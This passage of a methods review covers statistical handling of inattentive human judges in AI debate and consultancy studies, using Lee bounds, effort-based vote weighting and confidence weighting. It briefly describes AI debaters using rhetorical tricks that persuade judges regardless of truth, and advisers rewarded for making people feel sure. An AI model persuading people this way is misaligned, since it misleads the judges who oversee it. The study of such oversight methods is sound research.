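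The method concerns judges who would pass the check under either protocol, and it assumes that the protocol affects passing in only one direction. For example, if consultancy is more tiring, some judges who would pass in debate will fail in consultancy, but everyone who passes in consultancy would also pass in debate. The consultancy judges who pass are then the group of interest, while the debate judges who pass also include some who would have failed in consultancy. Researchers know how many of these extra judges there are but not which ones, so they calculate the result twice, assuming first that the extra judges were as accurate as possible and then that they were as inaccurate as possible.

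In two arms of the study by Carro and colleagues, 53 of 92 debate judges and 39 of 80 consultancy judges were right in their final judgments. For an invented example, suppose that these were the judges left after researchers had randomly assigned 100 to each arm and excluded eight from debate and 20 from consultancy for failing a check.

1. The share who passed is 92% in debate and 80% in consultancy, so 12 of the 92 debate judges are extra.
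2. If all 12 were right, removing them leaves 41 right out of 80, or 51.25%.
3. If all 12 were wrong, removing them leaves 53 right out of 80, or 66.25%.
4. Consultancy accuracy is 39 out of 80, or 48.75%, so the advantage of debate is between 2.5 and 17.5 points.

The table compares this range with results from other analyses of the same data. The first row shows the result if half the excluded judges in each group were right.

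| Analysis | Debate | Consultancy | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 judges assigned to each protocol | 57% | 49% | 8 points |
| Only judges who passed | 57.6% | 48.8% | 8.9 points |
| Lee bounds | 51.3% to 66.3% | 48.8% | 2.5 to 17.5 points |
| Bounds without the one-direction assumption | 45.8% to 73.6% | 43.1% to 54.2% | −8.3 to 30.6 points |

The first row covers all judges, whether or not they were engaged. It needs no bounds for the excluded judges because the researchers have those judges' verdicts. Bounds would be necessary only for people who left without giving a verdict.

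The last row shows how much the range depends on the assumption. Debate may tire some judges because they have two speakers to follow, while consultancy may tire others because they have to ask the questions. Up to eight judges in 100 could then fail only in debate and up to 20 only in consultancy, so as few as 72 might pass both checks. The range becomes almost 39 points wide and includes a substantial advantage for consultancy. Aronow and colleagues, who extended these bounds to experiments with more than two groups, warned that the bounds can be too wide to be useful.

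Bounds also do not account for sampling error. With 80 judges in each group, the lower bound of 2.5 points has a standard error of about eight points, so the example could not rule out that debate has no effect.

When verdicts are either right or wrong and both groups start at the same size, the width of the Lee bounds is usually the difference between the numbers of judges kept, divided by the smaller number. Here it is 12 ÷ 80, or 15 percentage points. If one protocol keeps 90 of 100 judges, the other has to keep at least 86 for the width to stay under five points. Researchers can narrow the bounds somewhat by calculating them separately for judges whose first answers were right and judges whose first answers were wrong, then averaging. Making the check equally easy to pass under both protocols narrows them more, because it removes most of the difference in how many judges are kept.

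## Weighting judgments by estimated effort

Reweighting keeps every verdict but gives less weight to those that appear to reflect less effort. Researchers may want to use it to combine several judges' verdicts on one question into a single answer, or to estimate how accurate judges are under a protocol. These tasks need different methods, because weights that improve a panel's answer can distort an estimate of accuracy.

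### Combining verdicts on one question

Let *e* be the probability that a judge was engaged, which researchers might take from a two-group model of response times, and let *p* be the probability that an engaged judge is right. If disengaged judges guess, the chance that a verdict is right is

*q* = *e* × *p* + (1 − *e*) ÷ 2.

Suppose the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. A judge picks answer A with probability *q* if A is correct and 1 − *q* if it is not, so a vote for A multiplies the odds in its favor by *q* ÷ (1 − *q*). If judges err independently, the odds from all the votes multiply together. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

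ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)),

and the panel should choose the answer with the larger total.

With *p* = 0.75, a judge with *e* = 0.9 is right 72.5% of the time and has a weight of 0.97. A judge with *e* = 0.3 is right 57.5% of the time and has a weight of 0.30. The first judge, who probably read the debate, therefore slightly outweighs three judges like the second, who probably skimmed it.

Researchers don't need to know *p* precisely, because the panel's choice depends only on the ratio between the weights, and that ratio rises from 3.0 to just 3.7 as *p* goes from 0.55 to 0.9.

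The table shows how often a panel of five would be right if two judges had an *e* of 0.9 and three had an *e* of 0.3.

| Method | Panel is right |
|---|---|
| Count all five votes equally | 74.4% |
| Drop the three low-effort judges and toss a coin if the other two disagree | 72.5% |
| Weight all five votes | 77.0% |

Excluding judges performs worst because the two who remain disagree 40% of the time, and even three judges who mostly skimmed would resolve those disagreements more accurately than a coin flip.

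Weighting lowers accuracy when a debate misleads the people who read it. On Liu and colleagues' story of the missing briefcase, the judges who explained their verdicts were right only 29% of the time. If engaged judges were right at that rate, the same weights would lower the panel's accuracy from 29% to 27%. The correct weight for an engaged judge would then be negative, but nobody can apply it without knowing in advance which debates mislead.

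### When careless judges make the same mistake

The derivation assumes that careless judges guess independently, so their errors tend to cancel, but they may instead follow a shared rule. In educational testing, *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* reports that a rapid guess seems to depend more on an option's position than on whether it is correct.

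In a consultancy, the obvious rule for a disengaged judge is to accept whatever the adviser says. A judge with *e* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.75 who follows this rule when disengaged will accept a correct adviser 92.5% of the time and an incorrect one 77.5% of the time. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the adviser is correct, with a weight of ln(0.925 ÷ 0.775) = 0.18. A rejection is evidence that the adviser is incorrect, with a weight of ln(0.225 ÷ 0.075) = 1.10. This is the same weight as a verdict from a judge who was certainly engaged, because this judge rejects only when engaged.

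The next table applies this to five judges who all have an *e* of 0.3, when the adviser is right half the time.

| What judges do when disengaged | How the votes count | Panel is right |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Equally | 64% |
| Accept the adviser | Equally | 54% |
| Accept the adviser | 1.10 for a rejection, 0.18 for an acceptance | 70% |

One such judge working alone would be right 57.5% of the time. If careless judges accept the adviser's answer, five such judges with equally weighted votes are right less often than one. With the corrected weights, one rejection outweighs four acceptances. This weighting works only if careless judges almost never reject. If they rejected one time in ten, the weight of a rejection would fall to 0.71.

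In a debate, careless judges may side with whoever spoke first. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If nine judges voted independently at those rates, their majority would be right 79% and 29% of the time, respectively. Voting would widen the gap between the two speaking orders while raising average accuracy only from 52% to 54%. Any shared preference has this effect on a vote, whatever caused the gap in that study.

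Researchers can cancel out such preferences by showing each order of a debate to the same number of judges. Carro and colleagues prepared material for this by swapping the order of the arguments, which turned 100 pairs of claims into 200 debates. A consultancy has no order to swap, so researchers would have to pair each adviser with one who argues for the opposite answer and give the two transcripts to different judges.

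### Estimating reliability from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They had medical records in mind, where several people may record the same fact about a patient differently. Applied to judges, the method works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each question as a provisional answer.
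2. For each judge, calculate how often they chose each answer when the provisional answer was A and when it was B.
3. Use those rates to weight the votes, and calculate a new probability for each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The rates from step 2 form a table called a confusion matrix. It can represent a judge who accepts nearly everything if researchers label the answers "adviser right" and "adviser wrong" instead of A and B.

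This method is weak because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If most of the panel accepts the adviser's answer without reading, the provisional answers will favor the adviser, and the one judge who reads carefully will look unreliable. Debate researchers can avoid this problem because they know the correct answers and can measure each judge's error rates directly, as long as they use different questions from the ones on which they combine votes. A developer who uses debate on questions without known answers can't check judges this way.

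*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) adds completion times to a Bayesian model for combining crowdsourced judgments. The model estimates the shortest and longest plausible times for each task and how likely each worker is to make a real attempt. Judgments outside that range probably come from people who were not trying, so they have less influence on the answer.

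The model was up to 11% more accurate than seven alternatives on two datasets in which workers decided whether a web address matched a name in a news article. In one dataset, 25 workers supplied 11,205 judgments, or about 450 each. Slower judgments were better on some tasks and worse or no different on others.

Few debate studies could support such estimates. Distinguishing a judge who is right 72.5% of the time from one who is right 57.5% of the time takes about 40 verdicts per judge, if the 15-point gap is to equal two standard errors of one judge's measured accuracy. Estimating separate error rates for correct and incorrect advisers takes about twice as many. Khan et al. collected about 45 verdicts per judge, which is barely enough for the simpler estimate. Liu et al. and Carro et al. collected only one per judge, which shows almost nothing about a judge's reliability.

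Researchers can still learn how behavior relates to accuracy across judges. A pilot might show, for example, that verdicts with a reading depth below 50% are right 55% of the time and other verdicts 75% of the time. Researchers could then apply the corresponding weights, 0.20 and 1.10, to the verdict of a new judge who gives only one.

Evidence from similar tasks suggests that the benefit of weighting may be small. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), crowd workers rated the truth of public statements. The study tried giving more weight to workers with better questionnaire answers or better scores on a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. This did not noticeably improve agreement with outside ratings, but it did not harm it either.

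Weights that are too similar have little effect on the verdict. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a scheme that converts the number of correct answers on a three-question reflection test into a weight between 0.5 and 1. With weights in that range, one judge on a panel of three could never outvote the other two. The test also measures how someone tends to reason, not whether they read a particular transcript.

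### Confidence as a weight

Judges' ratings of their own confidence can also serve as weights. These ratings are easy to collect and can reveal doubts that timing data would not show, such as when a judge read everything and found the evidence thin.

In Carro and colleagues' study, 27.6% of verdicts had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These verdicts were right 75.0% of the time, compared with about 56% for the rest.

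Weighted voting gained little from this difference. The team sorted judges who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their votes afterward. With votes weighted by confidence, 47 groups (65.3%) were correct, compared with 45 (62.5%) under plain voting. Weighting the judges' pre-debate answers also added two correct groups, 33 instead of 31, so the debate improved both methods by the same amount.

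The gain may have been small partly because the team used stated confidence without recalibrating it. The accuracy figures imply weights of about 1.10 for verdicts with confidence of 85 or above and 0.25 for the rest, a ratio of more than four to one. But if the weights are the confidence ratings themselves, a judge at 90 counts only one and a half times as much as a judge at 60 and cannot outvote two judges at 60. Weights based on observed accuracy might do better, but the team would have to estimate them from one set of questions and test them on another.

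Confidence would have been a bad weight in Liu and colleagues' study, where the 107 most confident judges (6 or 7 out of 7) were right less than half the time. The odds of choosing the side that used a rhetorical trick also rose by about 19% with each point of confidence, though this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). Weighting by confidence would probably have made the tricks more effective.

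A looser definition of "confident" does not explain the contrast, because the 107 judges were 29% of the sample, close to the share that Carro and colleagues kept. Chance is also unlikely to explain an accuracy gap of more than 25 points between groups of this size. Differences in the material are more plausible causes.

Carro and colleagues asked about real technologies, so judges could check the arguments against what they already knew, and their confidence could reflect that knowledge. Liu and colleagues used fiction, so all of a judge's confidence had to come from the debate. They also kept a manipulated debate only if the manipulation moved at least one of six AI judges toward the side using it and moved none away, which selects for debates that persuade regardless of the truth. If the arguments point strongly to the wrong suspect, the judges most impressed by them will be more confident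 and more often wrong. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each cause contributed.

Confidence also depends on the protocol. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy arm, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 while accuracy did not improve. Judges in the main debate arm became more accurate, but their average confidence ended lower, at 67.9. A single confidence cutoff would tend to keep more verdicts from consultancy, where the judgments were worse. A developer that weighted votes by confidence would also reward advisers for making people feel sure.

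Stated confidence works as a measure of effort only if careless judges admit that they are guessing. A careless judge can move a slider to 100 as quickly as to 50. A scoring rule that penalizes false certainty, like the one Michael and colleagues used, gives judges a reason to report their confidence honestly.

### Estimating accuracy under a protocol

Suppose half of the verdicts in a study have an *e* of 0.9 and half have an *e* of 0.3, and engaged judges are right 75% of the time. Accuracy across all verdicts is then 65.0%. Averaging the same verdicts with the voting weights gives 68.9%, which matches neither the 65.0% for all judges nor the 75% for engaged ones.

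Weighting can also create a difference between protocols, because the weights come from behavior after assignment and can introduce the same post-treatment bias as exclusion. In the exclusion example, equal numbers of skilled and less skilled judges are right 80% and 50% of the time under either protocol. If skilled judges have an *e* of 0.9 under both protocols, while less skilled judges have 0.8 in debate and 0.4 in consultancy, weighting by *e* gives an accuracy of 65.9% for debate and 70.8% for consultancy.

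Researchers who want the accuracy of engaged judges can instead solve the equation for *q*. If *ē* is the average of *e* across all verdicts,

*p* = (observed accuracy − (1 − *ē*) ÷ 2) ÷ *ē*.

In the first example *ē* is 0.6, so *p* = (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ 0.6 = 0.75, which is correct. This formula still works with some aligned errors that ruin a vote. A judge who always accepts the adviser's answer is right half the time if the adviser is. The same is true of a judge who always picks the first speaker, if the correct side opens half the debates.

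The formula makes the standard error two-thirds larger because it divides by 0.6. A mistake in *ē* also distorts the result. If the true average were 0.8 and researchers used 0.6, they would report 83% instead of 75%. And the engaged judges under one protocol may still be more skilled than those under the other.

### Lessons from the effort-moderated model

Educational testing has the best-developed version of this correction. Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, introduced the effort-moderated model, which estimates a student's ability from a test while allowing for rapid guesses. It uses the same kind of time threshold as response-time effort, with *S* equal to 1 for a real attempt and 0 for a rapid guess. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

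*S* × 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*b* − *θ*)) + (1 − *S*) ÷ *k*,

where *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *k* is the number of options. When *S* is 0, ability drops out of the formula, so the answer provides no information about the student. Scoring a test this way is therefore the same as leaving out the rapid guesses, and every response has a weight of either 0 or 1. Wise and DeMars found that the model fitted the data better than a standard one and that its scores agreed better with other measures.

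Wise and Kingsbury (2015), in *Modeling Student Test-Taking Motivation in the Context of an Adaptive Achievement Test*, measured the gain by simulating 50-question tests with rapid-guessing patterns copied from real students. Ordinary scoring underestimated ability by the amounts in the table, while the average error of effort-moderated scores was never more than about 0.1 points.

| Share of responses that were real attempts | Underestimate with ordinary scoring | 95% intervals containing the true score: ordinary scoring | Effort-moderated scoring |
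|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 16.1 points | 16% | 95% |
| 70% to 80% | 3.9 points | 70% | 94% |
| 80% to 90% | 2.0 points | 85% | 95% |

Weighting by estimated effort made the estimates less precise. For students who made a real attempt at fewer than half the questions, the standard error rose from 3.1 points to 5.4. The simulated students also behaved exactly as the model assumes, so real results would probably be less tidy.

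The real test records, from 285,230 students, support weighting individual verdicts instead of judges. After a student's sixth rapid guess, 67% of the remaining responses were still slow enough to count as attempts, and 53% of those were correct, about the usual rate. One student rushed through an almost unbroken run of 25 questions and then answered nearly all of the next 18 correctly. Giving that student a low overall weight would have discounted the good answers along with the guesses.

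Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, reached a similar conclusion about group comparisons, which are closer to a comparison of protocols. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people who each answered 20 questions and whose true abilities differed by one standard deviation. In the hardest case, 15% of all responses were rapid guesses, and the abler group made more of them. Ignoring the guesses made the estimated gap 0.154 standard deviations too small. Adjusting for each person's overall effort only reduced the error to 0.149, while treating each rapid guess as missing reduced it to 0.027.

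These methods require many responses per person. A student who rushes 10 questions out of 50 still has 40 usable answers, but if a judge gives only one verdict, weighting it at zero is the same as excluding the judge.

### Weighting compared with exclusion

Weighting loses less data than exclusion. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much data remains, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 400 verdicts have a weight of 0.97 and the low-effort half have a weight of 0.30, the effective sample size is 313. Excluding the low-effort half would leave 200. Weighting also avoids a sharp cutoff, where one extra second of reading could decide whether a verdict counts fully or not at all.

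Excluding judgments is easier to explain and check than weighting them. A reader can understand "we removed verdicts given in under 90 seconds," count the removed verdicts and put them back. To check a weight of 0.62, a reader has to know which indicators the researchers used, how they converted them into a probability of engagement, and how they assumed disengaged judges behave. If a few judges have very large weights, the result may also depend mostly on them without a reader noticing.

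Weighting gives an analyst more room to steer the result, deliberately or not. Three possible indicators, three formulas for turning them into weights and three assumptions about careless judges allow 27 analyses, compared with three for a speed cap of 300, 350 or 400 words per minute. Estimating the weights from whether the verdicts being weighted were right is worse, because it automatically raises measured accuracy.

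Researchers can remove most of this freedom by fixing the weights with pilot data and preregistering the formula before they see any verdicts from the main study. They should also publish each verdict with its weight and the indicators behind it, so that anyone can rerun the analysis with equal weights or a simple cutoff.
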